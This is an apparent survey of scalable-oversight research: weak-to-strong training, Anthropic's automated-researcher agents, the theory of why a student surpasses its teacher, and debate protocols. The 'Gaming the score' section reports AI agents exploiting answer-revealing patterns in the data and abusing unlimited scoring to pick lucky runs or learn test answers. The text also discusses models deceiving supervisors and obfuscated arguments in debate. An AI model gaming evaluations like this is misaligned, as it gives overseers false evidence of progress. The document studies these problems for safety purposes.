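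Burns and colleagues also identified two ways their set-up may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so imitating a human supervisor's errors may be easy for them. The students' pretraining data also contained human answers to similar questions, whereas no such text will exist for superhuman knowledge. To test the second concern, the researchers used an old image classifier to supervise a vision model trained on unlabelled images. The student still did much better than its supervisor, but recognising objects in photographs is not a superhuman skill.

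### Giving the problem to AI agents

PGR can be computed automatically, so an AI agent can try a method, get a score and try again. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used this loop to have a team of agents look for better ways of training a strong model on weak labels.

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, two small open models with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. A training run took less than two hours. Each of the three test sets required a choice between two answers. In the chat set, the model predicted which of two replies people preferred. In the mathematics and coding sets, it judged whether a solution or program was correct. Each set also included a test on different material from the training data. For mathematics, this test used problems from the AIME, a competition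 for strong high-school students, and for coding it used harder exercises.

To provide a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The first trained the student on all the weak labels, and the second only on labels the supervisor was confident about. The third drew on the student's own knowledge without using labels. The fourth trained the student to write critiques that would help the supervisor judge better. The best PGR among them on the chat set was 0.23.

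Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the chat set, each in an isolated workspace, and shared their findings and code. They could not see the true labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and receive a PGR. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Prescribing a fixed workflow also made them less effective.

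Within five days, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. This took 800 cumulative hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison with the two researchers is uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. One of the agents' simpler methods trained the student first on the half of the examples with the most confident labels and then, more gently, on all of them. It scored 0.68, though it is only a small change from one of the human baselines. Part of the agents' advantage therefore probably came from trying many variants and keeping those that scored well.

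### How one of the agents' methods works

One easy-to-follow example is EM posterior, a method that reached a PGR of 0.78. It treats each weak label as evidence about the true label and calculates how much weight to give that evidence.

The method first asks the untrained student which of two replies is better, using several wordings and presenting the replies in both orders. It then records how strongly the student favours one reply and how much that preference varies.

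Next, it estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example. The estimate depends on the supervisor's confidence, the student's preference, how stable that preference is and whether the two models agree. The method does this without true labels, by looking for the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.

It then combines the two sources using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, which is odds of 4 to 1, but the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time on examples like this, its choice multiplies the odds for A by 0.3/0.7, giving about 1.7 to 1. A then has a 63% chance of being better, so the method overrules the supervisor. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the odds for A fall to about 0.44 to 1, or 31%, and B is the more likely answer.

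The method then trains the student on these estimated probabilities. The trained student should judge better than the untrained one, so the method uses the student's new predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates and recalculate the labels. It does this twice. Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation-maximisation, which gives the method its name. After training, the student answers questions on its own.

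### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

Wen, Qiu and colleagues took two of the methods that the agents had developed on chat data and applied them to mathematics and coding. They allowed changes to numerical settings but not to the methods themselves. Anthropic gives the results:

| Method | PGR on mathematics | PGR on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' best on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second best on chat | 0.75 | worse than the weak supervisor |

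The best method's coding result was still about twice the human baseline. The second method relied heavily on the untrained student's judgements, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as EM posterior, which scored well below the 0.97 record. If the technical account is right, the record-setting method was not tested in this trial.

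The researchers attribute the failure to the first step. On the production data, Sonnet 4's base model had preferences between replies that were too slight to correct the labels. In the example above, if the student considers A and B equally likely, the odds start at 1 to 1, and the method always keeps the supervisor's label, provided that the supervisor is right more often than not. The method then adds almost nothing to ordinary training on weak labels.

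Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they did not extract all of the base model's knowledge. They only had it answer "A" or "B" immediately, and letting it reason first might have revealed stronger preferences. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data that revealed the right answers, without using the supervisor's labels or the student's knowledge. Others used the unlimited submissions to select lucky runs or learn about the test answers. The researchers had tried to remove such loopholes beforehand, but they predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic states that it detected and disqualified these entries.

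Unlimited scoring weakens the 0.97 result even without deliberate cheating. The agents used the chat test set to choose between methods, so the winning method probably fits its quirks and would do somewhat worse on new questions. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against true labels many times, but they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of these checks. In the Anthropic experiment, the results on mathematics and coding are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had developed the two methods on chat data.

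Tests designed to differ from the training data do not always reveal the problem. In mathematics and coding, tricks that exploited the data also did well on such tests. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend developing methods on several kinds of data and then testing them on entirely new datasets.

The episode is a warning for research on weak-to-strong generalisation, which relies heavily on PGR to measure progress. A high PGR shows that the student's answers match the true labels, but not whether the student produced them by using weak supervision well. PGR also requires tasks with known answers, as sandwiching does, so a developer would have to trust the chosen method to work on tasks without them.

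### What the student knew beforehand

PGR also counts what the student could already do before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) avoids this by measuring recovery from the untrained student's score, the same kind of baseline that Hase and colleagues used for easy-to-hard generalisation. Its method trains a small network to predict whether each of the supervisor's answers is correct, using the supervisor's internal activations. The student then trains only on the labels that the network rates as most reliable.

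The table shows their results for a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, averaged over five sets of multiple-choice questions. The PGR column is calculated from their accuracy figures.

| | Accuracy, % | PGR | Recovery from untrained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 52.6 | 0 | – |
| Student, untrained | 79.4 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Student, unfiltered weak labels | 86.0 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
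| Student, filtered weak labels | 87.1 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Student, true labels | 87.0 | 1 | 1 |

Here the student has a PGR of 0.78 before it learns anything from the supervisor, and plain training on weak labels raises that to 0.97. The same figure in the Anthropic experiment is more impressive because most of the baselines there, including a carefully optimised prompt for the untrained student, scored only about 0.2.

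Filtering gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on true labels in five of eight combinations of supervisor and student, and significantly better results in one. However, the filter must be trained on true labels from a related dataset. For mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on MATH and applied it to the harder problems in Omni-MATH, so the method also depends on easy-to-hard generalisation. The filter became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

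A reward model may do well on the kind of preferences it was trained on but badly on others. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests this for reward models trained on weak labels and reports three measures of transfer alongside PGR.

### Work since April 2026

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the 0.97 result. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reuses the experimental environment, but as one of 13 research tasks for testing whether AI monitors can spot cheating by agents.

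The closest follow-up, which shares two authors with the original, is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. This time the agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities, and the researchers held back another benchmark for a final check. The best methods passed that check and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

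Chen and colleagues also had an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored close to the released model on the ten failures. This result is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial for using automated research on production models. It is not evidence for weak-to-strong supervision, because the trial used established benchmarks to define good behaviour. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because research on them is safer to automate. In scalable oversight, by contrast, people could miss an agent's errors because their own judgement is flawed.

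Other researchers have extended weak-to-strong training from choosing between answers to writing them. *Allspark* (2026) describes several recent methods that transfer the change a weak model has undergone rather than its answers. Similarly, *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the next-word predictions of a 4-billion-parameter model with those of a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The difference approximates how predictions change as a model becomes more capable. Adding this difference to the predictions of an 8-billion-parameter student creates an artificial teacher, which the student learns to match on text the student itself writes. Average scores rose by 6.0 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding, even though both smaller models were weaker than the student.

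These gains could make training cheaper, but they are less informative about how people could supervise a stronger model. A human supervisor can provide labels and a level of confidence in each one, but not next-word probabilities for a whole vocabulary or the internal activations that Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter relies on.

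## Why a strong student can beat its teacher, and when it copies the teacher's errors

A student can beat its teacher only if it has a source of information besides the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues think this source is pretraining. A model trained on millions of opinions probably already represents the difference between praise and criticism, along with many irrelevant differences, such as length and topic. The labels only have to indicate which difference matters, which they can do even if many are wrong.

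Some of their results support this account. On many language tasks, putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well for the largest models as fine-tuning did, so the relevant knowledge was easy to draw out. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With true labels, a probe on the original model scored 72% on average, while fine-tuning the whole model reached 82%. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels first and then trained a probe on true labels, the probe scored 78%, noticeably more than the student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations.

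### Random and systematic errors

Suppose there are 1,000 film reviews, 500 positive and 500 negative, and 200 of the negative ones are sarcastic. One supervisor mislabels 200 reviews at random. Another labels every sarcastic review as positive and gets the rest right. Both are 80% accurate.

The random errors affect about a fifth of every kind of review, so most labels are right for any kind the student can recognise. With enough examples, the student's best guess is correct nearly everywhere. The other supervisor mislabels every sarcastic review. A student that recognises sarcasm can learn that sarcastic reviews are positive, which fits the labels perfectly but leaves the student at 80% accuracy. But if the student's internal representation groups sarcasm with other criticism, 300 of the 500 labels in that group are right, and the student will probably call the whole group negative. The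 result depends on how many cases the supervisor gets wrong and how easily the student can pick them out.

Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions, using simple classifiers. When the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers and did little better than the supervisor. When the labels were just as accurate but had random errors, the student was much more accurate than its labels. On the language tasks, they also flipped the labels of the longest questions, and students learned this easy pattern much faster than they learned a real small model's errors.

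But students do learn some of a real model's errors. In reward modelling with a large capability gap, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires true labels. Choosing it with the weak labels gave only about a third of that gain.

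### Misfit: the part of the labels that the student cannot fit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this argument for tasks where the answer is a number. They measure the distance between two sets of predictions f and g by their average squared difference:

d(f, g) = average of (f(x) − g(x))² over inputs x

Their main result is

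d(student, truth) ≤ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher)

Here "teacher" means the weak model's predictions, "student" means the strong model's predictions after training on the teacher's labels, and "truth" means the correct values. The last term is the misfit, the student's remaining error after training when measured against the teacher's labels. So the student's error against the truth is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

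Suppose two molecules both have a true score of 10, and the teacher labels them 13 and 9. The student represents them identically, so it must give them the same score, and the best fit to the labels is 11. The teacher's mean squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, the student's misfit to the labels is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, and the student's error is 1, which equals 5 − 4. The student has removed the part of the teacher's error that differed between the molecules but kept the part they shared, which is that the labels were one point too high on average.

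The proof is geometric and depends on three conditions. First, the functions the student can learn must form a convex set, so that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of a fixed internal representation. Second, the true function must be in the set. Third, the student must find the function in the set closest to the teacher's. The lines from that closest point to the teacher and to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows as in Pythagoras' theorem. If the truth is only nearly in the set, or the data are limited, the guarantee weakens by corresponding error terms. If the student can fit the weak labels perfectly, the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

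Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was close to the misfit on synthetic data and when predicting properties of molecules. They also suggest that, among students trained by different teachers, one should pick the student with the lowest teacher error minus misfit. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this rule picked the best of eight students. However, all eight had errors above their predicted maximums (1.07 against 0.90 for the best student), so the extra error terms mattered. The rule also requires knowing the teacher's true error, which is usually unknown when people supervise a model on work they cannot judge.

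A student that disagrees with its teacher may be better or worse than the teacher. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the one with the worse representation was the student, the amount of disagreement (the misfit) matched how much accuracy the student lost.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification, which is closer to most weak-to-strong experiments. Their student combines many classifiers, about 100 in some experiments, and trains on a loss that reverses the roles of student and teacher in the standard loss. The guarantee is for cross-entropy, so it does not directly imply that the student will get more answers right.

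### Expansion: errors surrounded by correct labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains the same effect through similarities between examples. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

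A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing more. Copying the rule's errors is harder for a student that gives paraphrases the same answer. Suppose the rule mislabels an admiring review because it mentions a "horrible" villain. Many paraphrases of that review have correct labels, so the student can match the wrong label only by contradicting the correct labels on those paraphrases. Lang and colleagues call the required property expansion. Roughly, any sizeable group of correctly labelled examples must have enough neighbours among the mislabelled ones, where two examples are neighbours if paraphrasing can turn one into the other.

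If the student always gives neighbours the same answer, and some further conditions hold, their bound for reviews of one true class becomes

student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α is the teacher's error rate on those reviews and c measures the strength of expansion. A value of c = 0.5 means that any large enough group making up 40% of the correctly labelled reviews has neighbours among more than 20% of the mislabelled ones. When c is above 2/3, the last term is negative, so the student's error must be lower than its disagreement with the teacher.

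Lang and colleagues estimated c by generating paraphrases with language models and trained a linear classifier on a pretrained text representation. Errors are the worst of five runs.

| Reviews | Estimated c | Teacher's error, % | Student's error, % | Student's error where the teacher gave no label, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11 | 4 | 16 |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33 | 35 | 29 |

The student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews, where expansion was strong, but achieved no net reduction in errors on positive ones. It also did much better than chance on reviews containing neither word, for which it had never seen a label. This is only one small test, and estimating c required true labels, so the theory is currently more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

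Both theories describe a student that fits the teacher's labels as closely as its representation allows. Disagreement with the teacher lowers the limit on the student's error in Charikar and colleagues' inequality and raises it in Lang and colleagues'. These results are compatible because disagreement helps on the teacher's errors and hurts elsewhere.

### What pretraining contributes

Both theories take the student's representation as given. Two papers from May 2026 examine where it comes from and how training on weak labels changes it.

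*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified model in which the correct answer depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional space, and learning the task means finding that direction. It represents pretraining by a standard statistical method that finds the direction along which the inputs vary most. A student that starts from a random direction makes essentially no progress, even with true labels. If pretraining starts the student close enough to the right direction, training on weak labels keeps it nearby, and its remaining error depends partly on the teacher's bias. The proof guarantees this only for starting points within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the right direction, depending on the type of network, but in simulations the training worked from up to about 50 degrees away.

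The student in this model can represent the teacher exactly, so it avoids copying the teacher only because its training is limited. In longer simulations, a well-pretrained student quickly did better than its teacher, but its error then slowly rose back towards the teacher's.

Yao and colleagues also tested 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models, from different points in pretraining. Supervisors with about 1 billion parameters trained them to predict which replies were more helpful or more harmless. The earliest versions, including about the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Performance rose in later versions and then levelled off. The researchers call this a phase transition, although they also describe the improvement as progressive. For Pythia on harmlessness, the accuracy of a linear probe explained about 90% of the variation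 in student performance, and probes predicted success better than pretraining loss did. This is good evidence that the student needs a suitable representation, but it is not very surprising, because the researchers trained only a linear layer on top of the frozen model.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let the student's representation change during training. Their student is a two-layer network with several skills, each depending on one direction in the input space. Pretraining has narrowed each direction to a small s-dimensional subspace but has not identified it. They prove that training on weak labels finds the target direction with roughly s^(3/2) examples, however many dimensions the full input has, and largely preserves the other skills. In their simulation, with 1,024 input dimensions and s = 128, suitable units in the student came close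 to the target direction within 10,000 steps.

When they say the student surpasses its teacher, they mean that it learns the teacher's speciality while keeping skills the teacher lacks. They do not prove that it does better at the speciality itself, and the teacher's errors limit how close to the target the student is guaranteed to get. In their comparison, ordinary fine-tuning did worse and overwrote related skills, but it used inputs from the whole space, while the weakly supervised student drew most of its inputs from the relevant subspace.

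### How human supervision may differ

The theories agree that a student gains by failing to imitate its teacher's errors. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students agreed less often with the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though training pushed them to match its labels. This may not hold for human supervisors, because language models learn to predict human text in pretraining and so may find human errors easier to imitate.

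Burns and colleagues made imitation easy by adding the weak label to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The test is extreme, since a real model would have to infer the supervisor's opinion, but it shows that a capable student can gain almost nothing over its supervisor when copying is easy enough.

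A related worry is that a model may represent "what the supervisor would say" as readily as it represents the truth. The supervisor's opinion fits all the labels, including the wrong ones, so training favours it over the truth. Burns and colleagues hope to favour the truth by looking for answers that are consistent across related questions and require little change to the model. This may not be enough, because the model's representation of a person's beliefs could also be consistent and easy to draw out.

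A student could also mislead its supervisor deliberately. If the labels are fixed in advance, the student cannot influence its supervisor during training. The models in Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment could, because their reward depended on approval of their own outputs. A student could too if developers used its answers to collect new labels. Burns and colleagues' wider plan assumes that pretrained models are not already deceptive.

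Burns and colleagues' image experiment avoided the problem of human answers in the pretraining data, because the student had seen no image labels in pretraining. The old classifier was right 56.6% of the time and the larger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a fairly good PGR of 0.42. Weak supervision can therefore draw out a distinction that was never labelled in the model's pretraining data, at least when people can make that distinction themselves.

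### When teacher and student make the same mistakes

A student cannot correct an error that it would also make. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors (r = −0.85). Much of this correlation reflected differences in accuracy, and it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for them.

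They also found signs that supervisors add knowledge as well as drawing it out:

| | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1 |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5 |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3 |
| Supervisor or student trained on true labels is right | 89.2 |

The student trained on weak labels correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, though some of it could be chance, since two training runs will differ on borderline questions. If their explanation is right, the usual ceiling, which is the accuracy of a student trained on true labels, underestimates what a student could achieve.

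The potential for such gains may be shrinking. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. This is consistent with the finding that larger students copy fewer of a small supervisor's errors, because Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability. Their result suggests that a supervisor only slightly weaker than its student may make many of the same mistakes.

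Shared errors also limit the gain from combining supervisors. Charikar and colleagues suggest that a student trained by several weak models might gain nearly the sum of the individual misfits, but this seems plausible only if the models make different errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

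Errors in labels from several people might average out better than errors in labels from several models, at least on questions where people do not share a misconception. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between human forecasters.

### When the method should work

Weak-to-strong training is most likely to work when pretraining has already made the right distinction easy to find in the student's activations. Developers can check this with a linear probe, but they need some true labels, at least for a related task. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that the supervisor must also perform well on new examples and be well calibrated, and that the student must not train for too long. Human supervisors may be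 poorly calibrated, given how overconfident the participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment were.

The supervisor's errors must also be hard for the student to predict. Slips due to haste or tiredness mostly are, and having several people label each example would reduce their effect further. Misconceptions that most people share are predictable, and so is a tendency to trust confident answers. People are more likely to rely on such tendencies when they cannot check the work. The method should therefore be most reliable for cleaning up careless labels on tasks people could judge with more time, and least reliable on tasks they could not judge however carefully they tried.

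## Debate: the rules of the game and what has been proved about it

Debate is meant to let a judge evaluate the tasks on which weak-to-strong training is least reliable. Two models try to expose each other's mistakes until their disagreement comes down to a point that the judge can check.

### The rules

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the basic game:

1. Both debaters see a question.
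2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most useful true information.
5. The winner gains whatever the loser loses.

In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can't add anything that would change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because a debater who abandons an answer loses.

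A debate therefore follows one path through a tree of arguments and replies that may be enormous. If both debaters always choose their best reply, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play, without understanding the moves.

Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. They can train a reward model to predict the judge's verdicts, so people don't have to judge every debate. After training, the model can answer questions without debating. The rules don't require a debater to defend a false answer, but experimenters often assign one debater a false answer to test whether the honest debater wins.

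The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose the debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat and that a certain spot is its green eye. Bob, who claims it shows a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue above or below the spot, so Bob needs another lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, honest play should win, and they hope self-play would lead models to play honestly.

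### Settling a long calculation by checking one step

Suppose a calculation applies a rule 1,024 times in a row, and the judge has time to check only one application. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, agree on the starting value, but Alice claims that the final value is 57 and Bob denies it.

Alice begins by stating the value after step 512. Bob picks the first half if he rejects this value and the second half if he accepts it. Alice then states the value in the middle of that half, and they continue in the same way. The disputed stretch always starts from a value that both accept and ends at one that only Alice accepts, so if Bob is right, it must contain a wrong step.

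If Alice's only mistake is at step 700, the dispute narrows to steps 513–1,024, then 513–768, 641–768, 641–704, 673–704, 689–704, 697–704, 697–700 and 699–700. The tenth round leaves only step 700. The judge applies the rule once, sees that Alice's value doesn't follow, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice's initial claim had been right, she could have stated the true value every time, and any step that Bob ended on would have been correct.

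Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round, so a calculation of about a million steps takes 20 rounds. This version works only if every step has a single correct result, which rules out simulations that involve chance. Bob must also be able to tell which intermediate values are wrong.

### What the complexity theorem says

Irving and colleagues generalised this idea using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. If a single model can give it a proof to check, it can settle the problems in NP. For example, checking that two numbers multiply to give a third is easy, even when finding them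 is hard.

Adding an opponent extends this further. In a single round, Alice and Bob each make one statement, and Alice wins only if Bob has no good reply to hers. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. Complexity theorists think that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

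For example, counting the prime numbers below some very large number by testing every number would take far too long. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and they repeat this on that half until the range contains a single number, which the judge can test.

The theorem assumes that the judge follows a fixed procedure without error, that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and that both play optimally. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. They also worry about belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. Having several judges vote, or teaching people to judge better, might reduce this bias.

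Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge can decide a debate about a calculation made up of s simple logical operations by reading log₂(s) + 3 bits. With 1,024 operations, Alice writes down the result of every one and Bob names one as wrong. The judge reads the 10 bits that identify this operation, Alice's result for it, and its two inputs, for a total of 13 bits. This proof also assumes all-powerful debaters, and a logical operation is much easier to check than a sentence about the world.

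### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of the game with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found several loopholes, and the researchers designed new rules to close most of them. To stop debaters from being evasive, the researchers required them to list their claims explicitly, and the debate then focuses on one of them. Other debaters used ambiguous phrases and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers introduced cross-examination, in which a saved copy of an AI debater answers questions about a statement without knowing how the debate continued.

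They found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither side can locate efficiently. Suppose N is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that N is not prime, so both debaters know that it has factors, but finding them is very hard. Alice claims that N is prime anyway. She splits the possible factors, up to the square root of N, into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably pick the right range could factor N.

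If Bob guesses, each halving has a 50% chance of losing the factor. After ten halvings, the chance that the factor is still in the disputed range is 1 in 1,024. A number of the size used in cryptography would need about a thousand halvings, so the judge would almost always check a true statement, and Alice would win.

The judge could let Bob object that there is a mistake somewhere without saying where. But a dishonest debater can make the same objection to any long, honest argument. If the judge accepts such objections, long honest arguments lose, and if the judge dismisses them, obfuscated arguments win. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument whose steps nearly always hold up when checked.

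Barnes and Christiano don't regard the prime example as a real threat, because Bob could probably convince the judge that testing for primes is much simpler than factoring. They were more worried by their debates about physics. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they studied, and they saw no obvious way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has enough false premises to support the false answer. These examples come from one subject, so they don't show how often such arguments would succeed elsewhere.

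In the 1,024-step calculation, the honest side won because Bob knew which values were wrong. The PSPACE theorem assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power, which guarantees that he knows this. Barnes and Christiano concluded that without such power, debate can verify roughly those arguments that the debaters could write out in full. This corresponds to the complexity class MA, which is like NP but lets the checker use randomness. They also concluded that an argument is trustworthy only if checking random parts of it would reveal a flaw if its conclusion were wrong. This is true of short arguments, and of robust ones that only many flaws could overturn. The same problem affects iterated amplification, which also splits questions into parts.

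### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) took the first route in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Alice writes out every step of the argument, Bob names a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any mistake by going through the steps in order. Alice can no longer obfuscate in the prime example, because her argument would have to rule out every possible factor explicitly and would be far too long to write.

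If an argument has T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. If a model wrote a long contract, a person would therefore only have to read a few disputed sentences.

The protocol can also handle judgements that people disagree about. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and excludes a study because, she claims, 75% of people would find it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, several people assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to 75%.

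For this to work, small errors in the estimates must not add up to a large error in the conclusion. The number K measures how much these errors can affect the conclusion. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². The theorem is more informative about this growth than about the actual number of judgements. With K = 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, although a tighter analysis could probably reduce this.

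The guarantee also assumes that the models can predict human judgements very accurately, and that people could check the full argument given enough time. Many expert opinions do not meet the second condition. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could verify.

### Asking for probabilities instead of mistakes

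In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues returned to debates that explore only part of the argument. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. In the last round, a person judges what remains. If Bob's later estimates or the person's verdict show that he was wrong in the direction Alice named, she earns a reward proportional to the error.

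Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of N into eight ranges. Neither debater knows which range contains the factor, so Bob gives each one a 7/8 chance of containing none. Whichever range Alice picks probably has no factor, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/8. If Alice splits that range into eight again, the error shrinks to about 1/64. Alice earns almost nothing, and Bob wins because neither debater can find the flaw.

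This makes an honest prover's task harder. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 subclaims that must all be true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. That implies the whole claim is false, but each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains little by challenging any of them.

The protocol therefore works only if Alice can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument above has ρ = 100. Now suppose a claim needs most published studies to support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is only 4.

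If Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every subquestion, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward roughly in proportion to how often she answers correctly. Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, as long as there are few subclaims. The limit on a dishonest Alice's reward does not require stability, so when no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims but still doesn't reward false ones.

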